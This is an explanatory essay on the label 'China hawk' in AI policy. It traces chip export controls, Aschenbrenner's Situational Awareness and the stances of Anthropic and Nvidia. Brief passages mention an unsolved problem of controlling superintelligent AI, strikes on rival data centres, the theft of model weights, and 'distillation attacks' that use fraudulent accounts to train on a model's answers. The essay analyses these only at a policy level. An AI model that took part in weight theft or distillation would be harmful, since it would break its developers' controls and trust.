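# "China hawk" as a label in the debate over AI

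## What does "China hawk" mean when it is said of someone in AI?

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a China hawk is someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and to restrict China's access to what it needs to build AI, above all advanced chips. The label fits officials from both American parties, some think-tank researchers and some people at AI companies. They disagree about much else, including whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) is close.

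Thomas Jefferson wrote of "war hawks" in 1798, meaning Federalists ready to declare war on France, according to the reference entry *Doves and Hawks*. The pairing with "dove" came in 1962. The New Republic's *Hawks, Doves Origins as Metaphors for War, Peace Supporters* traces it to a magazine account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the hawks wanted to bomb the Soviet missile bases and the doves wanted a blockade. The Vietnam War then made both words common. "Hawk" describes a position relative to the other options being considered, and those options change. Even the doves of 1962 wanted to cut an adversary off from supplies, which is roughly what a China hawk in AI asks for.

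"China hawk" was in print by May 2003, when it appeared in an Asia Times headline about the Princeton professor Aaron Friedberg, cited in Lubman's study of how members of Congress talked about China. The Japan Times (2015) reported that many American experts once known as "panda huggers" were becoming hawks. Some of the later hawkishness may be for show. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than fifty American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly five hundred. They found a real spread of opinion on China, yet many participants perceived what they called "hawkflation" around them. If they are right, a person's tone is weak evidence of what that person would do, and asking about particular policies is safer.

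The most important policy in AI is export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it.

### How chip export controls work

Training and running the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the best chips, and manufacturers build them with tools from allied countries, as Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) explains. Very few companies make these tools. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States. If the Dutch, Japanese and American governments stop these firms from selling to a rival country, that country has less compute and trains weaker models, or trains them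 later.

Stopping only the chips would probably backfire. When word got out in September 2022 that Washington had blocked Nvidia's and AMD's best chips from China, critics pointed out that the lost sales would go to Chinese chip designers, who had been short of exactly that: customers. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* accepted the reasoning and argued that the full rules, published on 7 October 2022, met it by closing four points of the supply chain at once:

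1. Sellers needed a licence to ship high-end AI chips to anyone in China, and officials presumed that the answer was no.
2. Chip factories anywhere in the world could no longer make such chips for Chinese designers, if they used American software or machines. All advanced factories did.
3. American toolmakers could no longer freely equip Chinese factories to make advanced chips themselves.
4. American suppliers could no longer freely sell the components from which China might build its own chipmaking machines.

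The second item has worldwide reach because of the foreign direct product rule, under which the US government claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology.

The 2022 controls set technical thresholds for chips and factories. They covered a chip if it performed at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to cover chips that data centres link together to train large models, but not those in games consoles. A chip that missed either condition was legal to sell, and Nvidia was soon selling modified versions, the A800 and H800, in China. The Commerce Department banned those a year later. For factories making processors, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation (smaller is more advanced). SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached 14 nanometres only in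 2022, eight years after Intel, so the rule threatened an existing production line.

### Where the October 2022 controls came from

The legal tools predate President Biden. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, begins in 2019, when the first Trump administration cut China's Huawei off from American technology and found that suppliers could get around the ban by shipping from abroad. In 2020 it turned to the foreign direct product rule to close that gap. Meanwhile, two bodies outside the administration were studying other uses for the rule. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, which recommended export controls in 2021. The other was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank led by Jason Matheny, where Ben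 Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports on controlling the flow of chips. By 2021 all four had jobs in the Biden administration.

The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Three weeks before the rules appeared, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that for advanced chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100 chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. They went ahead without the Netherlands and Japan, which agreed to follow in January 2023.

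Worries about very advanced AI hardly figure in the official reasons for the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Critics on the left gave a different explanation. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) said that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and hence to the risk of human extinction, were "key players" in the decision. A follow-up, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), went further and argued that the controls gave every sign of CSET's direction.

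The personal links are real, since Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford and a foundation concerned with global catastrophes funded CSET. The claim that people with these links directed the policy goes further, and it fits badly with the Trump-era precedents and with the need for four departments and the White House staff to agree. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says that research in 2020 on scaling laws, which showed AI performance rising predictably with compute, convinced him that compute was the thing to control. He also says that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" and that nuclear weapons work and codebreaking would have justified them. As an author of the policy, he has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that concern about AGI partly drove the Biden strategy,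 but it places the spread of talk about imminent AGI in the administration after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the rules. Most likely, a forecast about AI led officials to target compute, and older military worries were enough to get the policy through.

### Four questions inside one label

People who use the label tend to run together four questions that a person can answer separately:

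1. Should the United States stay ahead of China in AI?
2. Should it deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them?
3. Should the government lead or fund a national project to build AGI first?
4. Should the United States refuse to slow down or bargain until it has won?

Almost everyone in Washington wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so wanting this does very little to distinguish a China hawk. Biden's officials wanted it, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 aims at "global dominance".

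People disagree more about denying China chips, and they differ in how far they would go. Buchanan describes his view as "maximalist". Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, pressed allies hard to match the American restrictions, but her department also proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800. In December 2024, while she was enforcing the controls, she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

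Calling for a national AGI project goes further still. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in November 2024. Buchanan is a maximalist on chips, but he doesn't ask for a national project. He assumes private companies will build the best models, and he wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to get good at using them. He thinks the lead in compute only gives the US more time, and he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field).

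People who take a hard line on chips can still support talks. Saif Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that the United States should impose chip controls, and in the same testimony he urged it to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to avoid a race to the bottom. Supporting a national project is also compatible with talks, since a government that ran the project would have something to trade in negotiations and could halt the project by order, which it can't easily do with several competing companies. Those who want to postpone all bargaining until victory should explain what they mean by victory. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern challenges them to say what the lead would have been for if America reached AGI a year or two before China and China then caught up.

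Someone who favors keeping a lead over China in AI and denying it chips is a China hawk in the ordinary sense. Readers have to check each person's answers to the other two questions individually.

### Selling chips in order to dominate

The label "China hawk" is hard to apply to someone who wants to sell chips to China because they want American dominance. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration reversed its own ban on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the Biden-era limits. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's.

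The underlying argument is serious, and critics made it in September 2022. Programmers who use Nvidia chips write for Nvidia's software, and switching away from it is hard. Each chip Nvidia sells in China therefore takes a sale from a Chinese competitor, along with the developers who would have improved that competitor's software. Khan and other defenders of the controls reply that the buyer also gets the compute, and that a Chinese company can make up for the limits of second-best chips by using enough of them.

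Much of this depends on what one thinks the race is. If AGI is near and whoever has it first gains a lasting advantage, the US could lose its lead by selling compute to China this year, and keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software would not make up for that. If AI is more like electricity, with decades of competition over markets, China's dependence on American technology may be worth having. Several Trump officials reject the idea that AGI is imminent, so their position is at least consistent. But it works only if China accepts that dependence, and Lutnick's remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers to avoid the H20.

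Such a person is not a China hawk by the definition here, because a hawk wants to restrict China's access as well as to lead. *Great Power Antinomies* makes the same distinction, between "China hawks" and a "tech right" of business leaders. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same administration says it will keep the very best chips out of China. Someone who would sell China the H20 but withhold every better chip counts as a dove in the 2025 debate, though that position would have seemed hawkish in 2015.

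### Accelerationists, pause advocates and cooperation advocates

An accelerationist wants AI to advance quickly for its own sake and would still want this if China gave up on AI, whereas a hawk would lose the main reason for hurrying. The two are easily confused because both can cite China as a reason to oppose regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety rules, called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and his firm paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI." A hawk could have written either, so a person's position on selling chips to China is a better way to tell the two apart.

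A pause advocate wants to halt development of the most capable AI, including American AI, usually through international agreement. They might well favour chip controls, since a halt is easier to police when fewer people hold the chips, but they don't value an American lead for its own sake.

Cooperation advocates put agreements and safety talks with China ahead of outcompeting it. They disagree with hawks partly about facts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI, that its leaders wanted AI mainly for economic development, and that it was keen to work with others on the risks. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, though in cautious terms. This evidence weakens the case of hawks who think Beijing is racing to build AGI, but it is much less relevant to those who worry about the Chinese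 army's use of ordinary AI.

### Description, insult and boast

"China hawk" is most often just descriptive. The Wire China's September 2025 history of the controls uses it without comment for those who pressed Biden to go further. *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks* (Drezner, April 2026) uses it for a Washington camp that has to defend Trump's foreign policy as tough on China. The label can also be an accusation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in November 2024 on the day of the congressional commission's report, blames the hawks for a race that it says rests on "threadbare evidence". By October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called China hawks "unpatriotic".

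Few people proudly call themselves China hawks. *The reluctant making of a China hawk*, in The Week, comes closest, but its writer adopts the label with "foreboding" and is discussing foreign policy in general rather than AI.

"AGI hawk" is rare and has no settled meaning. It is most useful as a name for a China hawk whose case rests on AGI being near and decisive for world power. Leopold Aschenbrenner is the obvious candidate. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, opens by saying that superintelligence will confer a decisive economic and military advantage. Unlike an ordinary China hawk, an AGI hawk would need a new argument if AGI turned out to be thirty years off. Buchanan's case for the chip controls, for example, would still stand.

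## What does Situational Awareness argue about China, and does the label fit it?

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling AI smarter than people. He says the company fired him for showing a safety document to outside experts, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay forecasting superintelligence by the end of the decade, and he started an investment fund based on the same forecast.

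Situational Awareness makes a five-step argument about China. First, AGI will arrive by about 2027. Second, whoever then gets superintelligence first will be able to defeat everyone else militarily. Third, China could be that country, partly by stealing American work. Fourth, a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety and later for a deal. Fifth, the state must therefore guard the AI labs and take charge of the last stage of development. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, so someone who rejects the second has much less reason to accept the fifth.

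### AGI by about 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) bases his date for AGI on past trends. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had added roughly another threefold, for a tenfold yearly gain in what he calls effective compute. He also counts the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work alone for long stretches. He compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size by the end of 2027 could produce models that do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. This "intelligence explosion" is his reason for thinking superintelligence could follow AGI so quickly.

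In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how models would become agents, since they learned to answer questions from internet text and no similar stock of text shows how to carry out a long project. Aschenbrenner replied that the models mainly had to learn a few habits, such as planning and noticing their own mistakes, and that this would take between six months and three years. Three months later, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research, so the premise that models would soon become agents looks much more plausible than it did in 2024.

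### A decisive military advantage

The China chapter of Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War as its model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, with roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. If superintelligence compresses a century of military research into less than a decade, he reasons, a lead of one to three years would give as large an advantage.

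But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and China has hundreds, so the premise holds only if superintelligence could also defeat a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He expects better sensors to find the submarines, mouse-sized drones to sabotage the launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He answers doubters by saying that the 1991 coalition also had only better versions of known technology, nothing godlike. But he offers no calculations, and a few surviving warheads might be enough to deter an attack. Specialists still disagree about the question. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mostly spread destructive power to more people.

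If *Situational Awareness* is right, China has good reason to act rather than wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would respond to any state's bid for sole dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and contends that this already describes the situation.

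A footnote in *Situational Awareness* warns of a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before someone gains a permanent lead. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the data centres and offer China a deal before it gets desperate. But he would make the offer once an American victory was clear, which is also about when sabotage would be most tempting. He could avoid this problem if China didn't notice what was happening, but then the race would hardly be urgent. Sabotage also has problems as a deterrent, because the attacker has to know which project is close to success and may have to bomb a nuclear power to stop it.

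### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner thinks China could outbuild the United States and steal whatever else it needed. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considers good enough. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Tripling the cost of making the processor would add only about 6 per cent to the cost of a data centre, because by his figures that manufacturing accounts for under 5 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Electricity would be the tighter limit, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

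Aschenbrenner worried more about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of Situational Awareness, he distinguished a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished system, from the "algorithmic secrets" needed to train the next one. He thought stolen weights would matter most once models could automate AI research, because China could use a copy to begin its own intelligence explosion, but that the secrets already mattered. He guessed that chip controls tripled the cost of compute for Chinese labs, while stealing the secrets could help them as much as having ten times the compute or more. Thousands of people at the labs had access to those secrets. Prosecutors had recently accused a Google employee of taking AI code out of the company by pasting it into a notes app and saving it as PDFs. Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs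 for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months.

Some people object that a stolen recipe is useless without practical skill. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese engineers plainly know how to train large models and that the recipe could be explained in an hour-long phone call. That seems right, but it is less obvious that China's government wants AGI badly enough to do all this.

### Is China racing to AGI?

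The top recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report was an AGI Manhattan Project. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing for Obsolete, found no evidence for this in the report. Its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend that America race to build it. Lovely also looked at China's 2017 AI plan, which aims for the country to lead the world by 2030. The plan's target for the size of the industry was only a little above ordinary market forecasts, which would be odd if China expected to build superintelligence. In a comment on the article, Gwern relayed an account from Steve Hsu, long a believer in Chinese technology, who had met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest in an arms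 race, and a quiet confidence that China could catch up later.

Readers of an EA Forum post, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, suspected that Aschenbrenner's essay had influenced the commission. That is plausible, but it is a guess. The commissioners left the plan vague. Michael Kuiken told Axios, in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that America had to be the first mover and that the programme would work through contracts with AI companies, but he left the rest to the executive branch. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in May 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans, Kuiken said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain". This assumption may be sensible for a defence planner, but it can't count as evidence, because nothing China showed in public could contradict it.

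Since *Situational Awareness* was published, Chinese models have come close to American ones, but Chinese spending has not. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts the best open Chinese models three to six months behind the American frontier in mid-2026. The United States has about ten times China's total compute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and China has no equivalent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Google, Microsoft and others are putting into data centres. Export controls must explain some of this, so low spending doesn't prove low ambition. Still, the low spending and the cautious wording on general AI in the five-year plan of March 2026 look more like an effort to follow closely and cheaply than a crash programme.

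Lovely's criticism applies more to Helberg than to Aschenbrenner, whom the article never mentions. Aschenbrenner wrote that Beijing probably hadn't grasped the importance of AGI yet, and he told Patel that he was "really uncertain" how seriously it took the subject. He predicted that China would start taking AGI seriously as AI began to automate programming and investment surged. Both have now happened, but no all-out Chinese effort is publicly visible. The forecast could still come true, but each year without a visible effort is evidence against it.

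### Who would wake China up?

The political commentator Richard Hanania worries less about Xi Jinping reading Aschenbrenner than about policymakers in Washington reading him and starting to treat AI as a weapon, because he expects Beijing to copy them. He thinks China's government takes many of its cues from the West. Western alarm about population growth inspired the one-child policy, and when the scientist He Jiankui made the first gene-edited baby, Western ethicists protested and China sent him to prison for three years.

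Hanania adds that an uninterested China is better for America whatever one thinks about safety. America gets the benefits without a serious rival if AI is easy to control, and can slow down without negotiating if it is hard to control.

When Patel raised the point, Aschenbrenner called it "a tough trade-off". He said that people were already taking AGI seriously and that the West had to wake up, so he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Officials in Washington have since talked about AI much as Hanania feared, but China's response has so far been milder than Hanania's theory would suggest.

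Other critics make a similar case from history. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the ozone hole. He found that great powers tended to fail when each treated the problem as a matter of its own national security, and did better when they agreed that it threatened everyone. If this holds for AI, Aschenbrenner's framing makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. But the causation may partly run the other way, because states may find it easier to see a threat as shared when they have no reason to race. Ozone depletion, for example, offered no country a military advantage. Biological weapons are a better precedent for the critics, since they have military uses and states still agreed to ban them.

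### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner considers it an unsolved problem to control AI much smarter than people. He thinks the leading developer may have to stop for six months at some point in the intelligence explosion, or move a large part of its compute to safety research. A developer two years ahead could do this and still be ahead, but with a lead of two months, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety".

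He also answers Gwern's question about what comes after winning. Once it was clear that it would win, the United States would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. His precedents are Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He considers a safety treaty before that point "fanciful", because either side could secretly race ahead.

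It is doubtful that a government that had built up such a lead would use it to slow down for safety. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" when the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Officials who have spent years saying that national survival depends on speed will find it hard to stop for six months because some safety tests look ambiguous. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that competing companies would find it even harder to stop, and that without a lead nobody could choose to. This explains why his plan needs a lead but doesn't show that anyone would use it for safety.

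### The Project

Aschenbrenner expects "some form of government AGI project", which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028. The government's relationship with the labs might be closer to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalisation. The labs would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would fund the work, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, and that America make a pact with democratic allies similar to the one under which it and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

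Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a government project is security. An expert told him that even after a crash effort by the companies, China could probably still steal the model weights if it made this its top priority, and that reducing the chance to single digits would more or less require a government project. He also doesn't want a chief executive to have sole command of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever built. He argues that courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

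Patel asked why officials who had never thought about AI safety would handle it better than researchers who had. "They might not," Aschenbrenner conceded, but he argued that companies racing one another would have no room for caution. Hanania doubts that the government would step in, because American politics has many veto points and the government left the internet mostly in private hands. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built with today's supply chain could bring Chinese sabotage into its data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

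It is fair to treat Aschenbrenner as an advocate for the Project, although he says his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive" and that the Project will happen whether or not people want it. He also calls it the only sane option, and he told Patel that getting it would require broad bipartisan understanding, which seems inconsistent with its being inevitable.

### The forecasts so far

Several of his predictions about China and the American state can now be set against events.

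| Forecast of June 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| China can compete with American labs | Held, judging by its models |
| China may build more compute than the United States | Wrong so far |
| Openly released models will trail by a couple of years | Wrong; the gap is a matter of months |
| American labs will leak key breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 | Unknown, since a successful theft may never come out |
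| A government AGI project will start by 2027 or 2028 | None by mid-2026, but the deadline is still ahead |

The third row is the most serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, locking down the labs delays China by only those few months, and the plan needs a lead of about two years. A commenter on the scorecard objected that open models remain too far behind to make the race less urgent. That may be true, but the plan would still lack its two-year lead.

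Aschenbrenner's political predictions have held up worse than his technological ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found in May 2026 that most of the political reordering he predicted had not happened or had reversed. He had expected tighter security, but there were commercial deals and looser export controls instead. The overall grades deserve some caution because the scorecard and Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026) both relied heavily on the AI model Claude, so where they agree, they are hardly independent judgments.

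### Hawk or "AGI realist"?

Aschenbrenner clearly answers yes to the first of the label's four questions, whether America must lead. He also supports denying China chips and called the export controls "incredibly prescient", though he thinks guarding algorithmic secrets matters more. An ordinary China hawk would probably put chips first. He wants a national project. His answers on slowing down and bargaining are mixed. He would pause for safety if America's lead allowed it, and he would bargain with China before the race was over, but only once America was sure to win.

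That makes Aschenbrenner a China hawk, or more exactly an AGI hawk, since almost all of his argument depends on superintelligence being close. Dubach calls him "the hawk". In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls his own position "AGI realism". He accuses "doomers", who want to pause, of ignoring the threat from dictatorships, and accelerationists of denying the risks and taking dictators' money. The three tenets of AGI realism are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". A China hawk with no interest in AI safety could accept the first two, but the third commits Aschenbrenner to giving up some of the lead when the safety evidence looks bad.

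## Who accepts the label, and who rejects it?

In the autumn of 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, complained on the BG2 podcast that some people wear the name "China hawk" like a badge of honour. "It's a badge of shame," he said, and he questioned the hawks' patriotism. He said he had first heard the phrase only a few years earlier. An opinion piece in Domino Theory attacked him for the remark and pointed out that Nvidia's shareholders stood to gain from selling to China.

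The Vandenberg Coalition, a conservative foreign policy group, answered that it wears the label "with pride". Anne Lord, its director of government affairs, also called John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, "a fellow China hawk". She was writing just after a defeat for her side, when Huang successfully lobbied to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have blocked exports of advanced chips to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, while American buyers were still waiting for theirs.

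In the Washington Examiner article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang should put the nation first*, the former US diplomat James Rogan likewise told hawks to be proud. But he owns Nvidia shares and accepted that the company needs some sales to China.

Huang and his critics both use the label for someone who would deny China Nvidia's best chips, but they disagree about whether doing so helps the United States.

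Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about a firm under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, presented the resignation as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, which advises clients on China. Sacks wants American dominance through sales, so he isn't a hawk by the definition used here. He aimed the insult "safetyist" at people worried about AI safety, who often want the same thing as the hawks on chips.

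### Amodei's "hawkish position"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State...*. The interview was probably the one in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, dated 13 September 2026, in which he also said, "We need to slow down." Kornick (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War*, that Amodei had suggested talks with China modelled on arms limitation.

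Amodei had already sounded hawkish in February, when he defended Anthropic's patriotism by talking about protecting the country from "autocratic adversaries like China", after Trump had ordered the government to stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026). In September he added a wish to slow down and negotiate. China's foreign ministry still criticized his call for the United States to curb Chinese AI the next day, according to Castillo and Chan in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

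Shultz thinks Amodei is stirring up a cold war with the country America most needs to work with on AI safety. He accuses Amodei of implying, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

Anthropic set out its policy at length in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. To get the first future, the company asks the government to do three things:

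1. Stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and the remaining sales of chipmaking tools.
2. Punish "distillation attacks", in which a Chinese lab opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American AI company and trains its own model on the answers.
3. Promote American chips and models abroad.

The paper doesn't propose a national AGI project. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but argues that they go best when America has a large lead. On the four questions the label covers, then, Anthropic clearly wants America to lead and to deny China chips. Its position on bargaining is close to Aschenbrenner's, except that Anthropic would start talks now.

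Anthropic also tries to limit what its position implies. It writes that it "deeply respects the Chinese people" and that its quarrel is with powerful authoritarian governments that have access to frontier AI. It objects to the word "race" because a race ends with one side winning for good, and it expects the contest to continue. But the same paper calls the competition for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute" and warns of a neck-and-neck race between the labs. The respect for the Chinese people may well be sincere, but it changes none of the three requests and would make little difference to a Chinese engineer who can't get chips.

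Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. Its Chinese competitors sell cheap models, and distillation copies Anthropic's product. Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern rather than a security threat. But Anthropic has also turned away some customers. Its head of national security told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China.

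### Did people worried about AI catastrophe back the hawks?

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many work on preventing an AI catastrophe. After the congressional commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024, some of them asked whether their movement was partly to blame. In Ben_West's EA Forum thread, one user wrote that they had spent the day in tears. Another objected that the commission clearly hadn't listened to effective altruists, since nearly all of those in AI safety thought arms races were bad.

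Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had heard that much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had been hawkish for years, and that several leaders "basically agreed with the China part of situational awareness". He called this rumour and gave it even odds. He was about 80 per cent sure that Anthropic's leaders had historically given the need to beat China as a main reason for building powerful models.

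A user called Dicentra remembered things differently, saying that CSET, the think tank whose researchers later helped write Biden's chip controls, was known for opposing escalation. By Dicentra's account, CSET's early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, and effective altruists helped with that work partly because they feared the exaggeration would feed an arms race. Dicentra granted that some of the same people supported export controls, but thought the controls were a more ambiguous case because they held China back without speeding America up. Habryka replied that the controls were a central example of hawkishness, and that beating China was the central motivation in everything he had written about them.

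Habryka and Dicentra can both be right. Habryka uses the word in its ordinary sense, but Dicentra is describing people who wanted to slow the Chinese programme without speeding up the American one, and it would be unfair to blame them for a Manhattan Project. There is also little evidence that the movement influenced the commission. One user went through the witnesses and found that only CSET had any link to effective altruism. CSET had given two testimonies, and on a quick reading neither clearly supported or opposed a race.

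The same thread shows an underlying disagreement about values. One user argued that pushing for a race is wrong even if there is only a 5 per cent chance that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is hard. Habryka explained that people in AI policy might accept a 5 per cent risk of losing control to remove a larger risk of Chinese victory, if they think a superintelligence loyal to the Chinese government would be about as bad as one that nobody controls. MichaelDickens replied that China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good experiences. Habryka agreed, but said that many effective altruists in AI policy disagreed.

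Another commenter suspected that people pick up these views in Washington, where it is risky to say both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it. If so, some of what Habryka heard was probably the "hawkflation" that Cerny and Truex's interviewees described.

### Chip policy since 2025

American policy has moved in both directions. The Trump administration banned Nvidia's H20, then reversed the ban, and in August 2025 granted licences for certain Nvidia and AMD chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

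The next argument was over the H200, a much stronger chip. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the controls under Biden and was now Anthropic's head of national security, urged the Senate not to allow its sale to China. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the biggest factor within America's control that could let China catch up. He thought the Biden administration had been too slow. He also rejected Commerce Secretary Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology, arguing that the Communist Party only tolerates other countries' dependence on China. The Trump administration approved H200 sales in January 2026 anyway.

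American policy turned back towards restriction in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China, because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic's May paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against the practice. It credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

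The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company based there. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American-owned company. Rhodium Group considers the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. It gives Anthropic much of the first item on its list, but leaves in place Nvidia's licences to sell the H200 in China.

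### Do the controls work?

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of sales in China had gone from 95 per cent to zero, and that he couldn't imagine a policymaker who would call that a good result. About half the world's AI researchers are in China, and he wants them to build on American technology. He and others who share his view also argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

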